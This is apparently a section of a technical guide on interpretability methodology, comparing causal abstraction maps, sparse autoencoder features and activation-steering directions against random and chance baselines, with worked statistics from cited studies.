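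Linear maps only partly solve this problem. They sometimes reached a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map may learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues also cite earlier work in which causal abstraction methods scored above chance on random models. There is also good evidence that networks encode some features non-linearly, so a low score with a linear map could mean either that the network doesn't implement the algorithm or that it does so in a form the map can't capture. Sutter and colleagues say they find the linear result intuitively more convincing but can't justify this formally.

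The same dispute arose over probes, because a more complex probe extracts more information but may also memorise more. Researchers proposed control tasks and measures that weigh accuracy against complexity, but did not agree on how powerful a probe should be. Arora and colleagues have since applied control tasks to causal abstraction. Control tasks and random networks cannot establish which map is right, but they can show when a map is too powerful to be informative. If a map scores 100% on a random network, no result on the trained network could be evidence for the algorithm.

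Such a check requires more than a couple of random networks. Mechanistic Validity's *How to Report a Baseline*, a web guide, asks researchers to report every IIA score with the average from three untrained models and to treat the difference as the contribution of learning. Three models are enough to reveal a map that fits anything, but a comparison with only three cannot give a p-value below 1/4. Subtracting the average is also questionable, because a trained network may reach its score in a different way from an untrained one, in which case the scores have no common part to subtract. The guide's own example reports an IIA of 0.48 for an MLP on subject-verb agreement but lists the untrained baseline as not yet computed.

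When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, IIA was low. The map had apparently learned to handle particular names rather than the pattern in which they occurred. A test set with new sentences but familiar names had not exposed this, so researchers need to test on unseen values of any feature the algorithm is supposed to ignore, such as new names.

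Even if a map is simple, generalises, and fails on random networks, it may not single out one algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that IIA scores one hypothesis at a time, so an incompatible hypothesis can score just as high. Limiting the set of acceptable explanations leaves fewer rivals, but the paper argues that researchers should report the limit as an assumption. If several explanations still fit equally well, it recommends reporting all of them.

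## Do sparse autoencoder features beat random features and chance?

Like probes and alignment maps, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is itself trained, so it might find features that look interpretable in almost any activations. Researchers have tested this by training SAEs on randomised models and by fixing part of an SAE at random values while training the rest. These random baselines often scored surprisingly well, but how close they came to ordinary SAEs depends on the metric and its chance level.

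### What the scores measure

An SAE's encoder computes how active each latent is, and its decoder holds the direction each latent adds to the reconstruction. A latent can therefore be meaningful because of when it is active, what it adds, or both.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used four common scores. Explained variance measures reconstruction:

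explained variance = 1 − (mean squared reconstruction error) / (variance of the activations)

An SAE that always outputs the average activation scores 0, and one that reconstructs every activation perfectly scores 1. Unlike loss recovered, this score is calculated from the activations alone, without the model's predictions.

To measure autointerpretability, one language model describes a latent based on up to 15 of the passages that activate it most strongly. A second model uses the description to predict which of 100 test passages activate the latent. Half of them do, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50.

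Sparse probing tests whether a single latent can identify a concept, such as positive sentiment. The researcher picks the latent whose average activity differs most between passages with and without the concept, then trains a probe on that latent alone. Random guessing scores 0.50 here too.

Causal editing is tested on the RAVEL benchmark. The researcher encodes "Paris" and "Tokyo", learns which latents to copy from Tokyo into Paris, and lets the model continue the text. After a good edit, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes (cause) and how often the other facts stay the same (isolation). An edit that did nothing would score about 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, which averages to 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues don't state this baseline, but one of their failed SAEs supports it. That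 SAE scored 0.485 on causal editing even though it had apparently learned nothing, with an explained variance of 0.000 and a probing accuracy of exactly 0.500.

| Score | What it tests | Level to subtract |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | Whether the latents together rebuild the activation | 0, for the average activation |
| Autointerpretability | Whether a description predicts when a latent is active | 0.50, for guessing |
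| Sparse probing | Whether one latent, or a few, can identify a concept | 0.50, for guessing |
| Causal editing | Whether swapping latents changes one fact and spares the others | About 0.50, for no edit |

We can compare a random baseline with a trained SAE by normalising the baseline's score as for circuits, with this level as 0% and the trained SAE's score as 100%. The result is the share of the trained SAE's gain that the baseline achieves.

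### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They repeated the training on four altered versions of each model:

- **All weights re-randomised.** Gaussian noise replaced every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix.
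- **Embeddings kept.** The noise replaced everything except the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into token scores.
- **Step 0.** The weights were those the model had before training began.
- **Noise control.** The trained weights stayed, but each token received a new random vector every time it occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation.

They scored 100 latents from each SAE with a test called fuzzing. A language model is given a latent's description and passages with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marks show where the latent is active. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

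In the largest model, the autointerpretability scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The gap was wider in the smaller models, where the randomised versions scored relatively low. This fits an earlier finding, cited by Heap and colleagues, that autointerpretability scores could be used to distinguish trained from random single-layer transformers. Explained variance and the similarity between original and reconstructed activations were also broadly alike for trained and randomised models. The re-randomised models resembled the trained one more closely than the step-0 model did, perhaps because the noise preserved the scale of the trained weights. Loss recovered was not useful for this comparison, because a random model predicts text badly with or without the SAE.

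The near-chance control suggests why the random models did so well. Each word keeps its own vector even when that vector is arbitrary, as with the probes on random networks. An SAE can therefore devote a latent to a particular word, and a latent that is active only on "the" is easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues gave words a new vector at each occurrence, the SAE could no longer do this, and the descriptions scored near chance even though the rest of the network was fully trained.

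To test for such single-word latents, they measured how widely each latent's activity is spread over different tokens. If s(t) is the share of the latent's activity that falls on token t, its token entropy is

H = −Σ s(t) × log s(t)

A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. The noise control also had high entropy, but its latents were nearly impossible to describe, so high entropy alone does not indicate quality. The trained models stand out for combining high entropy with accurate descriptions, which the average autointerpretability score does not capture.

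Random layers may also preserve structure that was already in the text. If an activation is a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, multiplying it by a random matrix gives a sum of the same features in new directions, and an SAE may still recover them. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found some evidence that random networks preserve sparse structure and some evidence that these networks make their inputs look sparser. The researchers did not determine which effect matters more in random transformers.

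### Recovering features that are known to exist

Nobody knows which features an SAE should find in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from a known list of features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four types of SAE, giving each one the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active ones. They counted a feature as found if the cosine between its direction and that of the closest latent was above 0.8. Random directions in 100 dimensions almost never come that close, so the chance level is practically zero.

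In the first version, every feature was equally common. Three of the four architectures (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained roughly 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK found three out of 3,200. TopK found 99.9% of the features. It allows the same number of active latents on every input, and Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

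In the second, more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features, and the other three found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

The 7% to 9% figure makes the result look worse than it is, because it counts rare and common features equally. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, so an SAE that found only those would identify more than half of what is active at a typical moment. This doesn't apply to the first version, in which all features were equally common. There, an SAE explained two-thirds of the variance with directions that were nearly all wrong, so explained variance alone can't show that an SAE has found the right features.

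The artificial features were also independent of one another, unlike those in real text. Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations would only make the task harder. They tested the same architectures on a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again came closest to the true directions.

### Freezing part of the SAE

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines by restricting what an SAE could learn.

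- **Frozen decoder.** Each latent keeps a random direction throughout training. The encoder learns as usual.
- **Frozen encoder.** Random weights determine which inputs excite each latent. Training can adjust only the threshold for activity and the direction the latent adds.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction starts at random and can move during training, but its cosine with the starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.

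They trained these and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens, using activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. Their abstract reports that the baselines match trained SAEs in autointerpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But no single baseline achieved all three scores, since the probing score came from the frozen-decoder baseline and the editing score from the soft-frozen one.

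The table gives results for the BatchTopK architecture at the middle of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 active latents per token.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.80 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
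| Frozen decoder, uniformly random directions | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen decoder, directions drawn to match the spread of real activations | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Chance or no edit | 0 | 0.50 | about 0.50 |

The soft-frozen SAE nearly matches the trained SAE on explained variance and equals it on causal editing. On autointerpretability, it scores 0.88 against the trained SAE's 0.90, which is 95% of the trained SAE's gain over guessing. That comparison comes from a single run with 200 latents per SAE.

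However, a soft-frozen direction is far from random by the end of training. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

direction = 0.8 × (random start) + 0.6 × (learned part)

where the learned part is perpendicular to the start and can point anywhere else. The latent can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a feature it needs to represent. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.02, so this is a great deal of learning. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has a probability below 10^−315 of lying within reach of any soft-frozen latent. That rules out an exact match, but an SAE could still benefit from thousands of partial ones.

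The rest of the table supports this reading. Tightening the limit from 0.80 to 0.95 lowers the soft-frozen SAE's causal editing score by only 0.05. Preventing the directions from changing at all lowers it by another 0.12, and explained variance falls from 0.691 to 0.430. Even a small learned component evidently accounts for much of the performance. The soft-frozen results show that an SAE can score well with directions that are only partly learned, but they don't show that random directions are good enough.

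The strictly frozen baselines are a better test of that claim, and they do clearly worse than the trained SAE on two of the scores. With the JumpReLU architecture, the frozen decoder and frozen encoder had explained variances of 0.58 and 0.60, compared with 0.85 for the trained SAE. On causal editing, the BatchTopK frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 in the main experiments with at least 160 active latents, while the trained SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74. The score with no edit is 0.5, so the frozen decoder achieved only about a third to a half of the trained SAE's gain.

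The SAE has 73,728 random directions to choose from, which helps explain how they can account for even half of the variance. Suppose an encoder could pick the direction closest to an activation, subtract its contribution, and repeat the process on what remains. In 2,304 dimensions, the best candidate typically has a cosine of about 0.09 with the remainder, so each step would remove about 0.8% of the remaining variance. After 160 steps, roughly 70% would be gone. A real encoder does less well because it has to choose all its latents at once. Korznikov and colleagues similarly hypothesize that the encoder mainly learns to select from a rich random dictionary.

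### What subtracting chance changes

On sparse probing, the frozen decoder looks almost as good as the trained SAE. Its score of 0.69 is 96% of 0.72. But half of all answers would be right by guessing, and once we subtract them the share falls:

(0.69 − 0.50) / (0.72 − 0.50) = 0.19 / 0.22 = 86%

If SAEs spread each concept over several latents, a probe that uses five of them should show a clearer advantage for the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues report that the best frozen baseline trailed by only 3.0% to 7.9% in this test, and conclude that trained SAEs have no substantial advantage here either. They calculated these percentages from the raw accuracies. The same correction, which measures the gaps as a share of the gain over guessing, raises them to between 7% and 18%.

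Guessing may be too low a baseline for probing. The researcher picks the best of tens of thousands of latents for each concept, and some will correlate with the concept by luck, as Korznikov and colleagues point out. Even with the frozen encoder, whose latents respond to random patterns, this selection gave an accuracy of 0.638. That gain over guessing is 62% of the trained SAE's gain. On this measure, training the encoder added only about 0.08 to the accuracy.

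This also helps explain why the frozen decoder does well at probing but badly at editing. Probing and autointerpretability depend on when latents are active. That is determined by the encoder, which was still trained when the decoder was frozen. Causal editing and explained variance also depend on the decoder's directions. The frozen encoder is therefore the stricter test of whether learning matters for probing and autointerpretability. About 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on autointerpretability, more than one might expect from random patterns but well short of a trained SAE.

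The statistical tests don't support the word "match" for all the baselines. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with frozen variants 30 times on each score, across two models, three layers and two architectures, using three training runs per SAE. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 on probing and 20 on causal editing. The other 19 comparisons, including all six between trained and soft-frozen SAEs on causal editing, were not significant, but with only three runs a test can easily miss a real difference.

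Causal editing was also much less informative outside the middle layer of Gemma. At a later layer, and in Llama, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 and most of the frozen ones about 0.49. Both are very close to the no-edit level, so the gap between them may be small only because neither kind could edit these facts. It isn't evidence that random features work as well as learned ones.

### Are the SAEs at fault, or the scores?

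Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. Heap and colleagues take the same position and say that SAEs may capture information from trained transformers that random transformers lack. This is reasonable because the learned parts of an SAE may be meaningful in ways these scores don't detect, as token entropy illustrates.

The synthetic test is evidence against the SAEs themselves, because the true features were known and three of the four architectures missed them. TopK is harder to judge. When Korznikov and colleagues applied the frozen baselines to TopK on real activations, the baselines again stayed competitive, so they conclude that TopK's success on synthetic data was probably an artefact of the simple setting. However, this conclusion relies on scores that, by their own argument, cannot detect whether an SAE has found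 the true features. TopK's scores would look similar whether it had found many of Gemma's features or very few.

More direct evidence comes from a language model built to have known features. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small model on children's stories with only eight neurons active at a time in each MLP. Each MLP's output is therefore a sum of eight known directions, the kind of sum an SAE is designed to recover. They gave an SAE the correct numbers of total and active latents, then matched each true direction with the closest latent. The average cosine similarity was 0.465. A transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input rather than from the output itself, reached 0.709.

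They describe this as a 53% improvement. But the best match among 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.24. Measured from that baseline, the transcoder's gain is about twice the SAE's. The SAE scored well above the random level, so it found some of the structure, but it missed much of it. The neurons of one small, unusual model may be a poor guide to the features of ordinary models.

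The same experiment shows that autointerpretability scores can distinguish neurons with one clear meaning from neurons with many. The sparse model's neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for the neurons of an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. After subtracting the 0.50 expected from guessing, the sparse neurons' score is about 3.5 times that of the ordinary neurons. But we can't tell from the score whether a clear meaning comes from the model's training or from the words in the text.

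According to a commenter's second-hand summary of Twitter posts in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several SAE researchers, including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, accepted Heap and colleagues' results but thought that the autointerpretability pipeline partly explained them. The commenter adds that it is unsurprising for SAEs to learn features of the data instead of the model. Heap and colleagues allow for something similar. A random network passes on the structure of its input, so an SAE that finds this structure may be describing the network correctly. On that view, the mistake is to assume that the model learned to compute every clear feature.

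Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE train all three frozen baselines on the same data, evaluate them on the same scores, and compare the results on each score separately. Each SAE in their study took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so the three baselines would add about 36 GPU-hours. This is feasible for a model of Gemma's size, though repeating it over several random seeds multiplies the GPU time.

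### How much of the score comes from the pipeline?

An autointerpretability score also depends on how the researcher produces it. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied four choices: the collection of texts, the random draw of passages that activate the latent, the language model that writes the description, and the wording of the description. The study used SAEs for the models Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and four versions of the score.

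| Score | Task for the language model | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict how active the latent is on each token | Correlation of 0 |
| Detection | Pick out the passages that activate the latent | AUROC of 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | Judge whether the marked tokens fit the description | AUROC of 0.5 |
| Purity | Label passages by concept, to see whether high activity is exclusive to it | The share of passages that contain the concept |

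For each score, the four choices together accounted for more of the variance than the SAE's architecture did. With simulation on Pythia, the random draw of passages alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the architecture for less than 7%. The architecture's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the choice of texts accounted for 50%.

To see whether individual latents kept their scores, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation:

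ICC = (variance between latents) / (variance between latents + variance within latents)

The variance within latents is how much a latent's score changes when the researcher varies one choice. An ICC of 1 means that the scores don't change, and values below 0.5 count as poor. Across random draws, the ICC was close to zero for simulation and purity, and no higher than 0.35 for any score. Detection was the most reliable overall, with an ICC of 0.75 on Pythia and 0.85 on Apertus when the model writing the descriptions changed. Fuzzing was unreliable throughout. Rewording the description was enough to lower its ICC to about 0.25, whereas the ICC for simulation stayed at 0.86 or above.

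This matters when picking the ten most interpretable latents. For simulation, detection and purity, the top ten from one draw overlapped with the top ten from another about as much as two random selections would, which in a pool of 250 latents is less than one shared latent on average.

Comparisons between whole SAEs are affected less, because they average over many latents and noise that affects each latent separately largely cancels out. Across the four collections of text, average detection scores on Pythia ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688. Average simulation scores ranged from 0.567 to 0.705, which could easily mislead a reader who compares two papers that used different texts. Such shifts matter less within one study, where all SAEs are scored on the same texts by the same judge. The overlap that Heap and colleagues found between trained and random models is therefore unlikely to come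 from a difference in pipelines. They relied mainly on fuzzing, though, and a noisy score makes real differences harder to see. This is a smaller concern because their results with detection were similar.

The shares of variance also depend on what the researchers chose to vary. The text collections included computer code, on which a latent for ordinary prose might reasonably behave differently. But even between two general collections of web text, the top ten latents by simulation overlapped less than chance would predict. The study also compared only a few SAEs, and including a much worse one would have increased the share due to architecture. Van der Ben and colleagues used one judge and one layer per model, and don't claim that the result holds for others. They ask researchers to report their texts, sampling method, number of draws, describing model and at least one measure of stability.

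### Comparisons with simpler methods

A high autointerpretability score doesn't guarantee that an SAE is useful either. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared their autointerpretability with how well their latents could steer the models' output. The rank correlation was 0.298, which means that the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs would also be better at steering about 65% of the time. When they selected the latents that most changed the models' next-token predictions, the correlation fell to about zero.

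The most direct way to test whether an SAE is useful is to compare it with a simpler method on the same task. *AxBench* (2025) did this for steering and found that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes how much of this result is due to the SAEs themselves. With a different method of labelling latents, SAE steering matched *AxBench*'s baseline for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Much of the original shortfall may therefore have come from the labels rather than the latents. Kantamneni and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for probing in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which van der Ben and colleagues cite together with *AxBench* as evidence that SAEs don't consistently beat simpler baselines on practical tasks. Researchers can use these comparisons to judge whether an SAE is worth training for a particular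 task, but not whether its features are real.

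## Is a steering direction's effect larger than a random direction's?

Papers often report a steering direction's effect as a change from the unsteered model. That change may come from what the direction represents, or just from moving the activations away from their usual values. Comparing the direction with random vectors can help separate these explanations, but the result depends on how researchers sample the vectors.

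### Why any large push has an effect

Steering replaces an activation h with h + c v, where v is a direction of length 1 and c is the strength of the push. When c is small, a behaviour score s changes by approximately

Δs ≈ c × (v · ∇s)

where ∇s, the gradient, points in the direction that raises the score fastest. The change is zero only if v is exactly perpendicular to the gradient, which a random direction almost never is. The activations of Llama 2 7B have 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction's cosine with the gradient is typically about 1/√4096, or 1/64. A random push therefore has roughly 1/64 of the effect of the best possible push of the same length, and a larger c magnifies both.

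When c is large, the approximation becomes inaccurate and the damage becomes more general. The later layers receive activations unlike those in training, and the text may become repetitive or incoherent. If the score is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, incoherent replies can lower it as much as steering along a direction that controls refusal. Comparing the result with the unsteered model can't distinguish the two cases.

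### How to draw a random direction

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) builds a steering direction from pairs of examples, such as the same question with a sycophantic answer and with a truthful one. For pair i, let d_i be the activation on the example with the desired trait minus the activation on the other. The steering direction is the average difference, rescaled to length 1:

v = mean(d_i) / ‖mean(d_i)‖

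The loosest null ignores the model's activations. The researcher draws every coordinate of a vector z from the same normal distribution and rescales the result:

v_isotropic = z / ‖z‖

These directions are isotropic, meaning they are equally likely to point any way in activation space. With the same c, they move the activations as far as the real direction does. They are a weak baseline because activations vary mostly along a few directions, and the later layers may hardly respond to movement along the others.

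A stricter null uses only the directions along which the activations vary most. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds k such directions, which form the columns of a matrix U. The researcher mixes them with k random normal numbers, a:

v_PCA = U a / ‖U a‖

Stricter still is a null that reuses the original pairs. For each pair, the researcher flips a coin to decide which example counts as having the trait, then recomputes the average:

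v_signs = (1/n) Σ ε_i d_i, where each ε_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability

This direction and the real one are built from the same examples, at the same layer and by the same method, so after rescaling they differ only in whether the examples were labelled consistently.

Researchers can also match the pushes by how much they disrupt unrelated outputs. They choose c separately for each direction, so that every push changes the model's predictions on neutral prompts by the same Kullback–Leibler divergence. For small pushes, the divergence is about

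D ≈ ½ c² vᵀF v

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the predictions are to movement in each direction. If every direction gets the same c, a random direction to which the model is insensitive gets a push that barely matters. Matching the divergence removes this handicap, and it works with any of the three ways of drawing directions.

### A verdict that changed with the null

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, applied all three nulls to a CAA direction meant to reduce sycophancy in the language model Qwen3-14B. They drew 320 directions from each null and matched the pushes by their divergence on neutral prompts. The CAA direction raised the logit difference between two possible answers by an average of 4.23 over 128 examples.

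They set a threshold of 0.01 in advance and corrected for the three comparisons with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by three, the next by two and the largest by one. An earlier run with 100 directions per null could not reach this threshold, because its smallest possible corrected p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03.

| Random directions | Draws that matched or beat the CAA direction | Corrected p | Standard deviation of cosine with the CAA direction | Draws with a cosine of at least 0.5 |
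|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0% |
| PCA, eight dimensions | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The CAA direction therefore passed against the first two nulls but narrowly failed against the third. It had a larger effect than 316 of the 320 sign-randomised directions and would have passed at the conventional threshold of 0.05.

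The last two columns help explain the result. Isotropic directions are almost perpendicular to the CAA direction, whereas a quarter of the sign-randomised ones have a cosine of at least 0.5 with it. The four directions that matched or beat the CAA direction were all close to it, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. The PCA directions fall in between. If the CAA direction lay wholly inside the eight-dimensional main activation subspace, its cosines with the PCA directions would have a standard deviation of 1/√8, or 0.354. The observed 0.338 implies that it lies almost entirely within that subspace.

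It may seem odd that random signs leave so much of the original direction in place. Let u be the CAA direction. Each pair contributes ε_i (d_i · u) to the randomised average along u. These contributions partly cancel, and what remains shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of pairs grows. But the length of the whole randomised average also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the two factors cancel when the researcher rescales it. The typical size of the cosine is then

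A = rms(d_i · u) / rms(‖d_i‖)

where rms is the root mean square over the pairs. A is large when the individual differences point mostly along the same line, and using more pairs doesn't reduce it. For this direction, A is 0.606, close to the measured 0.577. Luo and colleagues simulated the same quantity for 21 combinations of layer, behaviour and model, all from the Qwen series, and the standard deviation of the cosine ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

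A direction built from very consistent pairs can be harder to distinguish from the sign-randomised null than one built from inconsistent pairs. If every pair gave exactly the same difference, about half of the sign-randomised directions would be identical to the real one after rescaling, and the other half would be its exact opposite. The p-value would then be about one half however well the direction worked. Leaving the randomised averages at their original length would avoid this problem, but they would be shorter than the real direction and might have smaller effects for that reason alone.

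Luo and colleagues stress that the overlap doesn't invalidate the p-value. The test is valid if, when there is no real association, either example in a pair was equally likely to have the positive label. But the overlap limits what can be concluded from a failure, and they recommend publishing A and the distribution of cosines beside the p-value. Both can be computed from the stored activations alone.

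### How much of the effect needs that exact direction?

The same experiment shows how the effect varies with the angle between a random direction and the CAA direction. Isotropic random directions raised the score by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% of the CAA direction's effect. Someone who compared the CAA direction only with the unsteered model would attribute its whole effect to that specific direction, including the quarter that a random direction produces on average.

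Luo and colleagues pooled all 960 random directions. Those with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the CAA direction had 73% of its effect, and those with a similarity of about 0.5 had 85%. Many quite different directions would therefore have worked almost as well. The experiment supports the claim that steering in roughly the CAA direction matters, but not that this direction is uniquely tied to the behaviour. The pooled figures combine three kinds of direction that differ in more than their angle, and they come from one behaviour at one layer.

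Reversing the direction lowered the score by 3.90, which suggests that the effect is not just a result of disruption. If steering only damaged the model, it would be more likely to shift the score the same way whether or not the direction was reversed.

The study also required the direction to work on the examples where it does least well. The seventh-lowest of the 128 effects was −1.5, so the push backfired on at least seven examples. On this measure, the CAA direction did not significantly beat any of the three nulls. Luo and colleagues had not established how often this part of the test misses a real effect, so they treat the result as a failure to prove the claim, not as evidence against it.

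Two other directions passed the full test. One, which makes the model continue English text in French, passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, this time against 999 directions per null. The other, which makes text less toxic, passed only in DeepSeek. None of these three results still passed when a sensitivity analysis slightly relaxed the assumption that labels are interchangeable.

### Seven behaviours in four models

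Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested CAA more broadly, on seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, in four models with seven or eight billion parameters. For each behaviour, Raj chose the layer and strength on validation data, with a limit on how much accuracy the model could lose on three general benchmarks. This gave 109 settings, which Raj tested on new questions. The score is the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, and a gain is a change in the intended direction, up or down.

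The mean gain was 0.124 (95% interval 0.105 to 0.144). For each setting, Raj drew 20 random directions of each type and recorded whether CAA's gain exceeded the 97.5th percentile of their gains.

| Random directions | Mean gain, range across the four models | Settings in which CAA exceeded the 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic, equal length | −0.001 to 0.004 | 105 of 109 (96.3%) |
| Isotropic, matched by divergence on unrelated prompts | 0.000 to 0.014 | 92 of 109 (84.4%) |
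| Sign-randomised, equal length | −0.011 to 0.009 | 79 of 109 (72.5%) |

Matching the divergence made the isotropic directions harder to beat, as expected if many perturbations of equal length have little effect on the model. Sign randomisation was an even stricter null. Its pooled figure combines very different results across models, from 53% of settings in Llama 3.1 to 96% in Llama 2.

The means near zero are weak evidence that random directions have little effect. A sign-randomised direction is as likely to point against the behaviour as towards it, so large individual effects can cancel in the average. An effect that favoured one answer whichever direction was used would also tend to cancel, because the 109 settings include attempts to raise each behaviour and attempts to lower it. The spread of the random gains is more informative than their mean, so the last column is better evidence.

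Twenty draws estimate that spread only roughly. With the usual interpolation, the 97.5th percentile of 20 values falls between the highest and the second highest. By the same ranking argument as for random circuits, the chance of exceeding it by luck is between 1/21 and 2/21 (4.8% to 9.5%), not the nominal 2.5%. At that rate, about five to ten of the 109 settings would exceed it by luck, far fewer than 79. Raj therefore treats the percentages as descriptive. The settings are also not independent, because they come from only 28 pairs of model and behaviour, each with one layer and one underlying direction.

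Raj concludes that the effects are specific to the learned directions, while Luo and colleagues reached a negative conclusion about theirs. Much of this disagreement comes from their different criteria. Only 1.25% of the sign-randomised directions outperformed Luo and colleagues' direction, so it would have exceeded their 97.5th percentile and counted as a success in Raj's table. Conversely, about a quarter of Raj's settings failed a looser test than the one Luo and colleagues used. CAA clearly does better than random directions on average, but any particular CAA direction may not.

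### When the random direction moves the score

In Raj's experiment, steering in random directions had little average effect, so subtracting that effect would hardly change the result. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, found a case where the subtraction would matter more. They trained a probe to predict whether the next event in a story would change the relations between characters, then used the probe's direction to steer OLMo-3.1-32B as it wrote new stories. They measured the share of events in the new stories that changed these relations.

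Each condition, including one that used a random direction perpendicular to the probe's, had 100 stories. Steering with the random direction lowered the score by 6.6 percentage points at the second-highest strength and 7.8 at the highest. The measured effect of the probe's direction therefore depends on which baseline it is compared with.

| Strength | Push | Change from no steering | Difference from random direction |
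|---|---|---|---|
| Second highest | Towards social events | +17.1 points | +23.7 points |
| Second highest | Away from social events | −24.4 points | −17.8 points |
| Highest | Towards social events | +26.1 points | +33.9 points |
| Highest | Away from social events | −32.7 points | −24.9 points |

The direction seems better at removing social events than at adding them when compared with no steering, but the reverse is true when it is compared with the random direction. At half the strength used in the table's first two rows, the push towards social events was significant against the random direction (+6.7 points) but not against no steering (+3.6 points).

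The change from no steering shows what a user would see, and the difference from a random direction is closer to the steering direction's own contribution. But Jung and colleagues call their random control limited because they used only one direction, and another might have left the score unchanged or raised it. They would need to test many random directions to tell whether a typical one makes stories less social or whether this one happened to.

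The gap between the two opposite pushes doesn't depend on the baseline. It is 41.5 points at the second-highest strength and 58.8 at the highest. This is good evidence that the direction gives some control over the share of social events, although the steering also changed the shares of other event types.

Comparing opposite pushes was more informative in Gemma-4-31B, which Jung and colleagues tested on 30 stories per condition. At the second-highest strength, pushing either way along the probe's direction lowered the score by exactly 23.7 points, because every steered story had degenerated into text with no recognisable events and so scored zero. None of the stories written under the random push degenerated. The probe's direction therefore had a much larger effect than the random one, but it did so by wrecking the text. A comparison with that random direction alone would have made the probe's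 direction look important for social events.

### Beating random directions does not identify what was steered

A direction can also beat random ones, and steer both ways, while controlling something other than the intended behaviour. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built CAA directions from questions in which a model labels conduct as taboo (always option A), normal (always B) or expected (always C). A direction built to favour "expected" might therefore represent either that judgement or the letter C.

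The researchers tested whether steering favoured a letter or its assigned meaning by keeping the directions fixed and reassigning the letters. They also subtracted the average effect of five random directions of equal length. With the original letters, steering raised the log-likelihood of the target answer relative to the alternative by 4.63. When A stood for expected, B for taboo and C for normal, steering still favoured the letter that had originally marked the target, by 3.00, while the answer with the intended meaning lost 0.33.

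On average across four models, the letter had a larger effect than the meaning under all five reassignments. On another dataset, in which models judge actions as good, acceptable or bad, the directions' effects depended more on the meaning than on the letter. This difference may not be due to the task alone, because Gao and colleagues steered at later layers, where letters have the most influence, in the first experiment and at middle layers in the second.

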